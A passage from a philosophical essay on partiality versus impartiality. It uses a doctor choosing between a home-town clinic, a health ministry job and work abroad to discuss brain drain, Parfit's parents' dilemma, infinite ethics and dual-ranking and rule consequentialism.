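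Local people may also learn about needs that a distant donor would miss. When police raided homeless camps in Pearlman's town and people lost their heaters, neighbours heard about it and raised money for new ones. Other needs are hard to quantify. A woman who hadn't had her hair done since her teenage daughter died of cancer asked her network whether anyone could come and do it, and several people offered. Pearlman argues that the care and solidarity in such exchanges are valuable in themselves, so counting only their effects leaves out part of their value.

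These are good reasons to take part in local life, but they don't show that the doctor should take the clinic job. Pearlman argues against the view that people are obliged to do the most good possible, and she defends local help as one good option among others. On her view, the doctor may stay but doesn't have to. Her examples also involve small sums and a few hours, so distant people lose much less than they would if someone spent a whole career on local work. She agrees that someone who doesn't think maximising is obligatory could give 10% of their salary to highly effective charities and still join a local network.

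Unlike someone who donates abroad, a doctor who works there would meet her patients, learn what they needed and perhaps come to care about them, so she could have much of what Pearlman values whether she worked at home or abroad. And if everyone helped only their neighbours, poor communities would have very little to share among themselves.

The town's claim would be stronger if it had paid for the doctor's training on the understanding that she would return, or if it could find no other doctor. Many health workers in poor countries are in both situations, with their country in place of the town.

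### A doctor trained in a poor country

Blake and Brock (2016), in *Justice, Fairness, and the Brain Drain*, give figures from between 2000 and 2012. Japan had about 21 physicians per 10,000 people, roughly 100 times Malawi's rate of one per 50,000. In 2000, Ghana trained 250 nurses and lost 500 to emigration. In 2002, 75 nurses left Malawi for the United Kingdom, equal to 12% of the nurses living in Malawi.

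The World Health Organization projects a worldwide shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030, mostly in low- and lower-middle-income countries. It estimated a shortage of 5.8 million nurses in 2023 and reported that 23% of nurses in high-income countries were born abroad. Some of those nurses trained in the country where they now work, so the figure overstates how many moved after qualifying.

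Suppose Amina has just qualified as a doctor in Kenya, where the government paid for her training, and a British hospital offers her a job. Gregory Lewis estimates that an additional doctor prevents 62 DALYs a year in Kenya and 2.5 in the United Kingdom. On those estimates, Amina would do about 25 times as much good by staying. Any special duty she has to her compatriots also favours staying, so a utilitarian and a patriot would give her the same advice. The doctor with three offers faces a conflict because the people who would gain most from her work live elsewhere.

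The two views would no longer agree if Amina had an offer from Burundi, where Lewis's figure is 141. A utilitarian would tell her to leave Kenya, but her duty to her compatriots would still be a reason to stay.

### What she owes and what a state may enforce

Gillian Brock and Michael Blake both find the emigration of educated people from poor countries morally troubling, but they disagree about what those countries may do to stop it. Brock argues that citizens have spent scarce money on training students and can legitimately expect to benefit. Emigration also removes the people most likely to build and maintain good institutions. She would therefore allow a government to make graduates repay the cost of their training or, in some circumstances, stay and serve for a few years at most before leaving. She applies this only to poor states that are reasonably responsible and legitimate.

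Blake replies that such rules would probably fail, since fewer people might train if they knew they couldn't leave. He also thinks the rules are unfair, because they place the burden of global injustice on a few people who did little to cause it. A nurse from Malawi would have to give up years of her career while a nurse from Norway could work anywhere. His main objection is that a state has the right to govern people within its borders, but no right to keep them there. He concludes that some inequalities are "moral tragedy", because no just means could remove them.

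Blake's main objection is strongest against a ban on leaving and weaker against a bill for training, which Amina could pay from Britain, though the bill might still be unfair. Goodin observes that states may tax citizens living abroad, which suggests that a tax on emigrants would depart less from existing practice than an exit ban would. A service condition would be easier to defend if Amina had accepted it before she enrolled, because it would then resemble a promise.

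However, this dispute is about governments, and Amina could have a duty that no government may enforce. Blake could consistently think that she ought to stay and that Kenya must let her go. How much she owes depends on why she owes it. If she owes Kenya for her training, she can repay the money and leave, even if her patients then have no doctor. A duty to help maintain the country's institutions might instead require some years of work there. If the duty comes from her patients' need and her ability to meet it, as in Carbonell's case of the surgeon, she could leave once she had found a replacement, and it wouldn't matter who had paid for her training.

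A worker can therefore owe more than the state may enforce. If Kenya's government were too corrupt to meet Brock's conditions, it would lose any right to delay Amina, but sick people would need her just as much. A law requiring three years of service might also be justified in general and still bind a graduate who owes less because no hospital can afford to employ her.

The destination country also has duties. *Compulsory Public Service and the Right of Territorial Exit* notes that an ethics of brain drain would normally include the responsibilities of the states that recruit and employ skilled foreigners. In Goodin's terms, a rich country that recruits from a poor one is taking doctors from an understaffed ward. Amina didn't create that system, which gives her some excuse for accepting the offer, but that doesn't help the patients she would leave.

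### Money and skills sent home

Emigration may do more good than these figures suggest. Kolers, in *Debating Brain Drain*, describes the optimistic view that everyone gains, since the country of origin has one fewer unemployed person and usually receives money from the migrant. The economist Hillel Rapoport has presented evidence of important gains from skilled migration, but Brock (2016) argues that this evidence is not enough to make the case. The answer may well differ between countries and professions, but Amina can at least work out what would have to be true in her own case.

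By Lewis's estimates, an additional doctor's career in Kenya is equivalent to a donation of $413,000, and one in the United Kingdom to a donation of $17,000. To make up the difference of $396,000, Amina would have to give away $9,900 a year for 40 years. The table repeats the calculation for doctors from two other countries.

| Country the doctor leaves for the UK | Good lost by leaving, net of good done in the UK | Donation needed each year |
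|---|---|---|
| India | $76,000 | $1,900 |
| Kenya | $396,000 | $9,900 |
| Burundi | $923,000 | about $23,100 |

A doctor from India could probably afford this on a British salary, but one from Burundi would find it very hard. The estimates are uncertain, and the calculation assumes that all the money goes to highly effective charities. Most migrants send money to relatives, who may gain much less per dollar than a charity's patients. For a utilitarian, it doesn't matter whether the donations help Kenyans. If Amina pays for bed nets in another country, she may do more good than she would have done at home, but she does nothing for the compatriots who paid for her training.

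Bringing skills home could satisfy both claims. Suppose she trains in Britain for five years and then works in Kenya for 35, where she is *k* times as effective as she would otherwise have been. This prevents more DALYs than staying in Kenya for all 40 years if:

5 × 2.5 + 35 × 62*k* > 40 × 62

She would need to be only about 14% more effective. But people who plan to come back often settle abroad. If she had an even chance of staying in Britain for the rest of her career, she would have to be more than twice as effective on her return to justify the risk.

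Remittances can also bring duties to family and country into conflict. If Amina's parents need money more than they need her with them, a British salary might pay for their medical care and her brothers' schooling. A person who ranks family above fellow citizens would then have a reason to approve of her leaving the country that trained her.

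## What are the main objections to ranking people by closeness?

If Amina leaves Kenya to earn a British salary and pay for her mother's medical care, her family gains and the patients she would have treated lose. Those patients might reasonably ask why her mother should come first. Other objections are that ranking people by closeness can harm the people it favours, that its weights are arbitrary, that it resembles racism, and that it misdescribes the ties people have.

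### Unfairness to outsiders

Scheffler calls the complaint on behalf of people like Amina's patients the distributive objection. It is made on behalf of everyone whom a special duty leaves out, whereas the voluntarist objection is made on behalf of the person who must bear the duty.

Lange illustrates the objection with a society of three people, A, B and C, who at first owe one another only general duties. Then A and B become friends. The friendship is rewarding in itself, and it also gives them special duties to each other. C loses in three ways. Favours that A and B might have done for C, beyond what they owed, now tend to go to each other. When A can't fulfil a general duty to both B and C, C always goes without. And A's special duties to B sometimes override A's general duties to C.

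Suppose A, B and C each spend six hours a week helping the other two and divide the time equally, so each also receives six hours. A and B then become friends, and each gives the other five hours and C only one, while C still gives three hours to each of them. A and B now receive eight hours each, and C receives two.

The usual reply is that A and B owe each other more without owing C any less. They could each keep giving C three hours and give each other two extra hours from their free time. C would still receive six hours, while A and B would each receive eight but also give eight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that insiders bear the burden of helping other insiders, so the balance of burdens and benefits may stay the same for everyone.

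This answer works well for the lost favours, since C had no right to them. It works less well when A has no free time left. It also requires general duties to have a limit, because someone with a duty to do as much good as they could would have no spare time for a friend.

Choosing a career is a hard case for the reply, because a person has only one working life. If the doctor spends hers at the clinic, she can't also spend it helping the strangers abroad. She could still send them money or work there during her holidays, which might satisfy a limited duty.

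A defender could add that C can make friends too. A stranger loses when the doctor helps her father instead of him, but he gains when his own daughter helps him. However, his daughter may have no medicine to give him. Special duties can bring further advantages to people who already have rewarding relationships, at the expense of people with few relationships or little money. If A and B were rich and C poor, every hour A and B spent helping each other instead of C would widen the gap between them and C.

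Friends may still owe each other something extra, but the objection shows that people can't decide what they owe their friends and then give outsiders whatever is left. They also need to know what they owe outsiders, which may be a good deal if their families are already comfortable.

### When both parents put their own child first

C loses because A and B favour each other. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a dilemma in which partiality is bad even for the people it favours. Two parents who can't communicate must each choose between giving their own child a benefit and giving the other parent's child a larger one. The table uses invented numbers.

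| | Second parent favours own child | Second parent helps the other's child |
|---|---|---|
| **First parent favours own child** | Each child gets 1 | First parent's child gets 4, second's gets 0 |
| **First parent helps the other's child** | First parent's child gets 0, second's gets 4 | Each child gets 3 |

Whatever the other parent does, a child gets one unit more if their own parent favours them (1 instead of 0, or 4 instead of 3). Two parents who put their own children first will therefore each favour their own child, and each child will get 1. If both had helped the other's child, each would have got 3. Neither parent has been selfish or made a mistake, and the children are worse off because both parents followed their principle perfectly.

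Two utilitarian parents would avoid this, because helping the other parent's child takes 1 unit from their own child and gives 3 to the other. A parent who multiplies benefits to their own child by some weight will favour that child only if the weight is greater than 3, so mild partiality does no harm here, but a weight of 5 or 10 does.

People choosing careers could face the same problem. Ines is a heart specialist whose father has lung disease, and Tomas is a lung specialist whose mother has heart disease. Their parents live in different towns, and both towns need doctors. A parent gains 1 unit of benefit from having their child nearby and 3 from having the right specialist. If both doctors go home, each parent gains 1. If each works in the other's home town, each parent gains 3. If Ines goes home and Tomas joins her there, her father gains 4 and Tomas's mother gains nothing.

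Partialists can reply that people should put their own families first, except where all their families would do better if everyone followed a different rule. Parfit proposed revising common-sense morality in roughly this way. Ines and Tomas can accept this exception without loving their parents any less, since each would be moving for their own parent's sake. Deontologists can also argue that if the two doctors promise to swap towns, each has a special duty to keep their word.

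Two colleagues can cooperate fairly easily if they can sign their contracts on the same day, but cooperation is much harder for thousands of doctors who will never meet, because each could go home and hope that the others don't. A public health service partly solves this problem by making everyone pay for the treatment of everyone else's parents.

Impartial people may have a similar problem. In *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*, Clark and Pummer discuss Larry Temkin's argument that people who each do the most good they can individually may produce a worse outcome together. They think his argument is more controversial than it first appears. People who share one aim can coordinate badly, for instance by all going to the same neglected region. But if they were following the best joint plan, none of them would have a reason to abandon it, whereas Ines would always be tempted to go home.

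The dilemma therefore gives partial people a reason to cooperate without giving them a reason to stop being partial. It also has little bearing on the doctor with three offers, because nobody abroad can help her father in return, so he would gain nothing if she left.

### Why ten and not nine?

In the parents' dilemma, the turning point was a weight of 3, which followed from the numbers in the case. Usually nothing shows that one weight is the right one. If the doctor multiplies benefits to her father by 10, to the townspeople by 3 and to her compatriots by 2, a critic can ask why her father's weight is 10 and not 9.

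The clinic beats the ministry by 160 to 150 if the weight given to him is 10, and by 150 to 147 if it is 9. But if it is 8, the ministry wins by 144 to 140. A small change in a number that nobody knows how to justify could therefore change which city the doctor spends her life in.

Utilitarians seem to avoid this problem. A weight of 1 needs no explanation, because it means that her father's pain counts as much as anyone else's. Strict priority needs no number, but moderate views need a weight somewhere in between. Kagan, who in Lange's view makes the most forceful case against partiality, argues that nobody can justify a moderate morality, whether it contains permissions or constraints.

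The best reply is that a boundary can be real without being exact. No particular minute separates day from night, yet noon is clearly day and midnight is clearly night. Clear cases also limit how much more a parent's own child can count than a stranger. If a mother is right to save her own child instead of two strangers, her child must count for more than twice as much as a stranger. If a father would be wrong to treat his son's sprained ankle while a stranger bled to death, and the death is 1,000 times as bad as the sprain, his son must count for less than 1,000 times as much as a stranger. That range is still wide, but further cases would narrow it.

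Utilitarians need rough numbers too. Lewis compared doctors using disability-adjusted life years, which depend on a judgement about how bad it is to be blind or in pain, and no one can make that judgement exactly. The analogy is imperfect, because Lewis was estimating how much people lose, while the doctor is deciding how much it matters who bears the loss. But it shows that a theory can rely on imprecise weights without being false.

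The doctor can also reach some conclusions without an exact figure. Suppose any weight from 7 to 10 is reasonable for her father and the other weights stay the same. The ministry beats the programme abroad throughout this range, so she can rule the programme out. The clinic beats the ministry only if her father's weight is above about 8.6, so there may be no definite answer about which of those two is better.

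Vagueness is therefore not a serious objection in itself, but it would be more serious if partialists had no good reason to prefer a weight near 10 to one near 2. Clear cases help only people who accept them, and a utilitarian would deny that the mother should save one child instead of two. Lazar's account explains why betraying a parent is worse than failing a stranger, but not how much worse. A doctor who simply wants to live at home could probably find a weight that allows it.

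### Race, nation and mere similarity

Even if we knew exactly how much extra weight to give people close to us, giving it to the wrong people would be indefensible. The clearest example is racial loyalty, which Sidgwick included in his list of loyalties and MacIntyre leaves out of his. Singer finds the omission revealing. He suggests that, after the crimes people have committed in the name of race, MacIntyre could not include it without admitting that we must judge inherited loyalties critically. To do that, we have to step outside those loyalties, which MacIntyre is reluctant to do.

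Singer's other examples show how obvious such exclusions have seemed. Paul of Tarsus urged Christians to do good to everyone, but especially to "the household of faith". In *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck says that nobody was hurt in an explosion that killed a black man, and Aunt Sally calls this lucky, because sometimes people do get hurt. The Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler wanted Germans to be decent and loyal to "members of our blood and to no one else".

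Singer argues that feelings of partiality come partly from evolution and partly from culture, and that neither origin justifies them. Some critics go further and say that an evolutionary explanation is a reason to discount special duties altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that perhaps we trust basic rules of logic because doing so helped our ancestors survive, yet few people think this undermines logic. Partialists still have to justify partiality, but an evolutionary explanation doesn't prove that they can't.

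Paul Gomberg argued in 1990 that partiality towards compatriots is no more justified than racism. Nationality resembles race in that most people are born into it and it can affect how rich, healthy and safe they are. If the doctor chose the ministry because her compatriots shared her skin colour, almost everyone would condemn her reason, so a patriot has to explain why shared nationality is a better one.

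One answer is that a relationship is more than a similarity. Two strangers of the same race have something in common, as two people with the same birthday do, but the doctor and her father share a history. On Lazar's view, citizens who maintain just institutions have also achieved something together. This answer easily distinguishes family from race, but it distinguishes nationality from race only where citizens share that work, so it does not support patriotism based on ancestry.

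Not every relationship deserves loyalty either, as the example of the white supremacist group shows. One could say that its members have duties to one another, but their duties to everyone else always outweigh these. According to the encyclopedia, this leaves open why a shared commitment to treating other people immorally should create any duties at all.

Race can also be part of a valuable relationship. People who have faced the same discrimination often support one another, and a doctor from a persecuted minority might want to work in its neighbourhoods for that reason. Few people would compare her to a supremacist, since her loyalty leads her to help people who have suffered unfair treatment rather than to inflict it.

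Whether partiality is objectionable also depends on the context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) treats impartiality, in its broadest sense, as a formal notion that can apply in many contexts, including non-moral ones. A person can therefore be partial in one part of life and impartial in another. The doctor might choose the clinic for her father's sake, but once there she shouldn't treat him before a sicker patient. If she joined the ministry, she shouldn't send her home town more than its share of the budget. Nepotism is objectionable largely because it brings private loyalties into a job that requires fairness.

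Gomberg's comparison is convincing about loyalty to people who are merely similar, but much less convincing about loyalty between parents and children. The case for favoring compatriots is less secure than the case for favoring family. If the doctor takes the ministry post for her compatriots' sake, she should be able to say what she has shared with them besides a nationality.

### Ties that don't fit in circles

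Hierocles drew his circles around one centre, so each contains all the smaller ones, but real ties don't always fit inside one another. If the doctor's brother has emigrated and changed his citizenship, he belongs to her family but not to her nation. Friends and colleagues have no circle of their own and may live anywhere.

Ranking people by closeness also makes it easy to confuse personal closeness with physical distance. In "Famine, Affluence and Morality" (1972), Singer wrote that it makes no moral difference whether he helps a neighbour's child ten yards away or a Bengali stranger ten thousand miles away. He later noted that, as far as he knew, nobody had disputed this about distance in itself. His critics thought he owed more to the neighbour's child because of the child's connection to him.

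As in the case of the poisoned drink, being nearby puts a person in a position to help but does not give anyone a special claim to that help. A friend can have such a claim from anywhere in the world.

A friend abroad could change the doctor's decision. With weights of 10, 3, 2 and 1, the clinic scores 160, the ministry 150 and the programme abroad 120. Suppose that Samira, her closest friend from medical school, would receive 10 of the programme's 120 units. If the doctor multiplies Samira's benefit by *f*, the programme beats the clinic when:

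110 + 10*f* > 160

So *f* must be greater than 5. The doctor should go abroad if she gives Samira even slightly more than half the weight she gives her father. She would miss this if she counted everyone abroad as a stranger.

It is also unclear how to count several ties to the same person. The doctor's father is her relative, her neighbour and her compatriot. He should count for 15 if the weights add up, but for 10 if only the closest tie matters.

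Partialists can answer these points by giving up the circles and looking at each relationship separately. The order from family to community to nation then becomes a rough guide to where people's strongest ties usually are. It may be accurate for someone who has always lived near their relatives, but not for someone who has emigrated or no longer speaks to them. A career can change the order too. After twenty years abroad, the doctor might be closer to her colleagues there than to anyone in her home town. Nested partiality therefore fails as a general rule, but people can still have special duties to particular individuals.

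### If there are infinitely many people

Nebel (2026), in *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality*, argues that equal concern for everyone may not even make sense, though many critics of partiality assume it does. Philosophers usually think of beneficence, the part of morality concerned with promoting well-being, as agent-neutral and impartial, meaning that it gives everyone the same aim and doesn't favour some people over others. Working within "individualistic ethics", in the tradition of the economist John Harsanyi, Nebel argues that if there were infinitely many people, a rational person who cared only about the good of each one would have to care about some more than others. He concludes that, on this approach, value must be fundamentally agent-relative.

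Infinity may be relevant to real choices. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, note that physicists take the idea of an infinite universe very seriously, and such a universe would probably contain infinitely many people. Russell (2022), in *Problems for Impartiality*, says that some of the same problems arise if the future is finite but we don't know how long it will last.

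Hong and Russell describe a related paradox that shows how the trouble arises. A hotel with infinitely many guests divides them into a red team and a blue team. Each team has a first group of 2 people, a second of 16, a third of 512, and so on without end. The hotel will give out cakes by one of two lotteries, each of which involves tossing a coin until it lands heads.

In the one-team lottery, an extra toss picks the winning team. If the first heads comes on toss *n*, everyone in group *n* of that team gets a cake. In the two-team lottery, nobody gets a cake if the first toss is heads. If the first heads comes on toss *n* + 1, everyone in group *n* of both teams gets one. In either lottery, a guest in the first group has a one in four chance of a cake, a guest in the second group has a one in eight chance, and so on. The two lotteries are therefore equally good for every guest, but the totals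 are different.

| Toss on which heads first comes up | Cakes in the one-team lottery | Cakes in the two-team lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 512 | 32 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,024 |

The one-team lottery gives out more cakes no matter when the first heads comes up, so it is sure to turn out better even though it is no better for anyone. With a finite number of guests, this couldn't happen, because equal chances for each guest would mean the same expected number of cakes, so neither lottery could be certain to give out more.

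Hong and Russell prove that four principles can't all be true:

1. If two options are equally good for every person, they are equally good overall.
2. An option that is certain to turn out better is better.
3. For any chance of a benefit, an equal or greater chance of some benefit would be at least as good for that person.
4. Large enough gains to some people can make up for losses to others.

Impartiality supports the fourth principle, because if swapping two people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse, one person's gain can make up for another's equal loss. Someone who wants to keep the other three principles therefore has to give up this kind of impartiality.

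One way to do so is to give people unequal weights that add up to a finite total, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Later groups would eventually count for very little despite their size, so more cakes would not always be better. Hong and Russell think this seems wildly unfair. Agent-relative value may be easier to accept, because each person could give the most weight to different people, so nobody would have to matter less from every point of view.

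But one can give up the swapping principle without favouring anyone. On one view that Hong and Russell discuss, an outcome is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good for every person. This view treats everyone alike, but it implies that saving a drowning child doesn't make the world better if the rescuer gets muddy shoes. Muñoz (2025), in *Impartiality, Anonymity, and Caring Who*, argues that treating outcomes as equally good whenever they differ only in who has which level of well-being rules out caring who is who, as well as partiality.

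A weaker principle, permutation invariance, requires only that rearranging people in the same way in two outcomes does not change which is better. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) describes a way of ranking infinite populations that satisfies both this principle and versions of the principles about what is better for people and what is certain to be better. However, another paper listed on Nebel's PhilPeople page raises a problem for permutation invariance when outcomes are uncertain.

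Impartiality about outcomes is also different from impartiality about what a person should do. Russell imagines he could give a life-saving medicine to his own child or to someone else's. Perhaps he should give it to his own child, but not because that would be better overall. The doctor could likewise have a special duty to her father even if his well-being and a stranger's were equally valuable, so she could defend that duty without Nebel's argument.

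The argument also does not support ranking family above nation and nation above strangers, because it implies only that some people must count for more, not which people. If unequal weights are the solution, the doctor could count everyone on Earth equally and give smaller and smaller weights to people in distant galaxies, in which case she would still go abroad.

Nested partiality doesn't avoid the cake paradox either. With weights of 10, 3, 2 and 1, every stranger has a weight of 1, so the paradox would return if all the hotel's guests were strangers to the doctor. She could avoid it by adding infinitely many circles beyond the last one, with weights that shrink fast enough, but these extra circles would have no effect on how she compares her father with patients abroad.

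## Can one moral theory contain both kinds of claim?

Ross's list of duties includes both the doctor's duty to her father and her duty to help strangers, but it has no rule for combining them. Several theories offer one, but they differ on which jobs she may take, and most require giving up something that utilitarians or deontologists care about.

### Ranking outcomes from one's own position

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad thought common sense holds that people have some duty to help anyone, but a stronger duty to help those connected with them, such as parents, friends and compatriots. He called this view "self-referential altruism". David Brink (2001), in *Impartiality and Associative Duties*, suggests that Broad should have described this altruism as variable in weight rather than limited in scope, since strangers also count, but less. On Brink's reading, Broad's view is the weighting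 version of nested partiality.

Later philosophers, including Amartya Sen in the early 1980s, developed a form of consequentialism that can include such weights. Under this theory, people should bring about the outcome that ranks highest from their own position. With weights of 10, 3, 2 and 1, the doctor scores the clinic at 160, the ministry at 150 and the programme abroad at 120, so she must take the clinic job. A colleague with no ties to anyone involved would score the same outcomes at 30, 63 and 120 and hope that she goes abroad, and the theory implies that neither of them is mistaken.

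It also means that the doctor needn't leave her father just because that would allow more people to nurse their own parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives a similar example, in which Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, so on an impartial ranking, Abe should break his. But Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so from his position, keeping his word can rank higher. Similarly, the doctor can rank her own neglect of her father as worse than two other doctors' neglect of theirs.

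However, a single ranking leaves a person free to choose only when two options tie. The doctor would have to choose the clinic over the ministry for a gain of 10 weighted units, even if she had always wanted to work in government.

### Is this only deontology in other words?

A more basic worry is that almost any theory can be rewritten this way, so doing it does not show that two theories have been reconciled. If we rank the outcome of every act a deontological theory permits above the outcome of every act it forbids, we get a form of consequentialism that gives the same verdict in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone could also turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory by assuming that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximizes pleasure.

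James Dreier accepts that the rewriting changes nothing important. He thinks two theories with the same verdicts in every possible case are one theory in two notations, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Even if he is right, the doctor's problem remains, because someone who scores the programme highest still disagrees with someone who scores the clinic highest, whatever they call their theories.

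A new notation can still be useful. Seth Lazar puts his deontological theory into consequentialist form so that he can apply it when people are unsure what will happen. Suppose the doctor's weights are 5, 2, 1.5 and 1, which give the ministry 105 and the programme 120. If the programme has a probability *p* of succeeding and would otherwise achieve nothing, she should prefer it to the ministry only when:

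120*p* > 105

So *p* must be greater than 0.875. A bare list of duties wouldn't allow her to work this out.

Douglas Portmore thinks the consequentialist version is also closer to the truth. In his *Précis* of *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011), he writes that he used to be a utilitarian but couldn't believe he should sacrifice his child's life for a tiny increase in the general good. He kept the idea that how we ought to act depends on how we ought to want the world to go. On this view, the doctor should stay if she has most reason to want the world in which she looks after her father.

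Critics reply that this explanation is backwards. Ross held that if broken promises are bad, that is only because breaking a promise is wrong. Likewise, perhaps the doctor should want to be with her father because she owes it to him.

Portmore's side can point out that some preferences don't depend on duties. If Sergio can rescue only one of two groups from drowning, and your child is in the slightly smaller group, you ought to hope that he rescues that group, even if he ought to rescue the larger one. The doctor could also hope that a surgeon operates on her father first, without thinking that the surgeon should. But if she were the surgeon, most people would say that she should operate on the sickest patient first. Portmore would then have to add that her role changes what she ought to want, and so her preference seems to follow from her duty.

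Christopher Howard raises a different objection, that the theory makes morality self-centred. If the mafia will kill five people unless you kill a sixth, you should refuse because of what you owe the sixth person, not because you prefer to avoid killing anyone yourself. Defenders answer that the sixth person's value can make that preference right. Daily Nous' *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism* similarly defines deontology as a belief in constraints that rest ultimately on a duty to respect persons. Under that definition, a person can be both a deontologist and a consequentialist.

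This may reconcile deontology with the idea that people should bring about the outcome they have most reason to want, but not with utilitarianism, because the doctor's ranking no longer counts everyone's well-being equally.

### Two rankings instead of one

Portmore's full theory restores permissions by using two rankings. One ranks outcomes by how much moral reason a person has to want them, and the other by how much reason she has all things considered, including non-moral reasons such as her own interests. An act is permissible unless some alternative is better on both rankings. Portmore thinks non-moral reasons can be strong enough to prevent a moral reason from becoming a requirement.

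Suppose the doctor's moral ranking uses the impartial totals and her overall ranking uses the strongest weights. (Her own loss of 15 units would lower the overall scores of both jobs away from home by the same amount, without changing their order.)

| Offer | Moral ranking | Overall ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Home-town clinic | 30 | 160 |
| Health ministry | 63 | 150 |
| Programme abroad | 120 | 120 |

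The clinic is best overall and the programme is best morally, so nothing beats either of them on both rankings. The programme beats the ministry morally and the clinic beats it overall, but neither beats it on both rankings. The doctor may therefore take any of the three jobs.

This fits the common view that going abroad would be admirable but not compulsory. It also avoids the strange result of Scheffler's prerogative, which forbids the ministry job while permitting one that does less good. The ministry job is permitted here only because the overall ranking gives extra weight to compatriots. If that ranking gave extra weight only to the doctor herself, the programme would come above the ministry job on both rankings.

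The theory still forbids some choices. A private hospital job in the capital that gave her father 3 units and her compatriots 40 would score 43 morally and 110 overall. The ministry scores higher on both rankings, so she may not take the hospital job. The theory also limits how much good she may pass up. If the programme did more than 160 units of good, it would come first on both rankings and she would have to go.

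The drawback of so much freedom is that the doctor doesn't really *owe* her father anything. The impartial ranking gives him no special moral weight, so her tie to him works like a strong personal preference that she may follow or ignore. Portmore himself doesn't want this result, because he thinks a parent has more moral reason to save their own daughter than a stranger's slightly more gifted one, and deserves criticism if they don't care more about her. He would therefore include special duties in the moral ranking too, which changes the verdict. The overall ranking below stays at 160, 150 and 120.

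| Weights in the moral ranking | Moral scores for clinic, ministry, programme | Jobs she may take |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 30, 63, 120 | All three |
| 8, 2, 2, 1 | 120, 144, 120 | Clinic or ministry |
| 10, 3, 2, 1 | 160, 150, 120 | Clinic only |

In the last two rows, the doctor may not take the job that does the most good. The theory contains both claims in every row, but how it balances them depends on weights it doesn't supply. Portmore says he has no general account of what people have reason to want, and doubts that there is one.

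The middle row also illustrates the technical objection that such theories violate transitivity, which Portmore's *Dual-Ranking Act-Consequentialism* tries to answer. The ministry beats the programme, and the programme and the clinic are level, in that neither beats the other on both rankings. Yet the ministry doesn't beat the clinic, as transitivity would seem to require. A defender can reply that two options may each have an advantage over the other without being exactly equal, so a third can beat one and not the other.

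### Judging a whole career

Portmore applies his rule to complete courses of action before single steps. A step is permissible if it belongs to at least one permissible course of action. He suggests that a reasonable balance over time between helping others and pursuing one's own interests may be what matters. This affects the choice of a career because a career lasts so long.

Suppose the doctor's father needs her only for the first fifth of her career, and the programme would still take her afterwards. If she worked at the clinic for that fifth and then went abroad, her father would gain 10 units, the townspeople 4 and strangers 96. This plan scores 110 on the impartial ranking and 208 on the overall one, so it beats a lifetime at the clinic and a lifetime at the ministry on both rankings. She may accept the clinic job now, because it is the first step of a permissible plan, but she must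 not stay there for her whole career.

She also can't escape this by deciding never to leave. In Portmore's example, Professor Horrible could accept an invitation to review a book and write the review, which would be best, but he intends to accept and write nothing. An ordinary consequentialist would have to say both that he should accept and write, and that he shouldn't accept. Portmore says he should accept, because he would write the review if he intended to, and a bad intention that he could change doesn't limit what he ought to do.

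### The rules that would do the most good

Rule consequentialism does not need personal rankings. Rule consequentialists judge rules by their results, and actions by whether they follow those rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* traces the idea to George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that moral rules aim at the good of mankind but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

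The leading modern version is Brad Hooker's, in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). He holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the set of rules that would have the best expected results if the overwhelming majority of people internalized them. People internalize a rule when they accept it so fully that they feel guilty for breaking it.

People have to learn these rules, and teaching them takes effort. McNaughton and Rawling (2014) explain in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles* that the best rules must be simple enough to learn and attractive enough that people will usually follow them. The best rules also let everyone give some people preferential treatment. Hooker suggests at one point that it would be better if people were impartially benevolent, but the tendency to favour friends and family is so deep that getting rid of it would be too great a burden.

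An invented calculation shows how this works. Suppose a quarter of doctors have an ailing parent at home, and each doctor does 120 units of good abroad or 30 at home. One possible rule tells all doctors to go abroad. Another excuses those with an ailing parent. If nine in ten doctors accept whichever rule society teaches, and the rest stay at home, the average good per doctor is:

no excuses: 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 30 = 111

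parents excused: 0.9 × (0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 30) + 0.1 × 30 = 90.75

The second rule is better only if teaching it takes at least 20.25 fewer units per doctor. In reality the gap would probably be smaller, because 120 units is what *one more* doctor achieves. If most doctors went abroad, the last to arrive would find few untreated patients there and would leave many patients untreated at home.

Similar reasoning supports a limited duty to help strangers. A rule that required people to give until they were nearly as poor as those they helped would be very hard to teach. Hooker proposes instead that people must help those in great need even when the sacrifices add up to a significant loss over a lifetime, but only up to a limit.

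These rules would probably require the doctor to make sure her father has good care and to give substantial help to people in great need. She could take any of the three jobs if she met both conditions, perhaps by paying for a carer if she went abroad or by donating part of her salary if she stayed. Staying would be right, whereas on Railton's theory it is wrong but blameless. But nobody has worked out the best rules in enough detail to say how large the donation should be.

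McNaughton and Rawling doubt that the case for friendship rests on how hard it would be to abolish. They imagine a society whose members enjoy bear-baiting so much that stamping it out would do more harm than good. Under Hooker's theory, the best rules there would allow it, so it wouldn't be wrong. Hooker can partly answer this because he counts the difficulty of teaching rules to each new generation, which hasn't yet acquired the taste. That answer may also weaken his case for family loyalty, if children could learn to be more impartial than their parents.

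### When few people follow the rules

Hooker tests rules by imagining that nearly everyone accepts them, but in practice many people don't, so his theory has the same problem as Murphy's fair-share view. Suppose a region needs 90 years of medical work and 100 foreign doctors could help. If 90 of them accepted a rule to serve for one year each, they would meet the whole need, and a stricter rule would achieve nothing more. But if only ten serve their year, 80 years of work remain.

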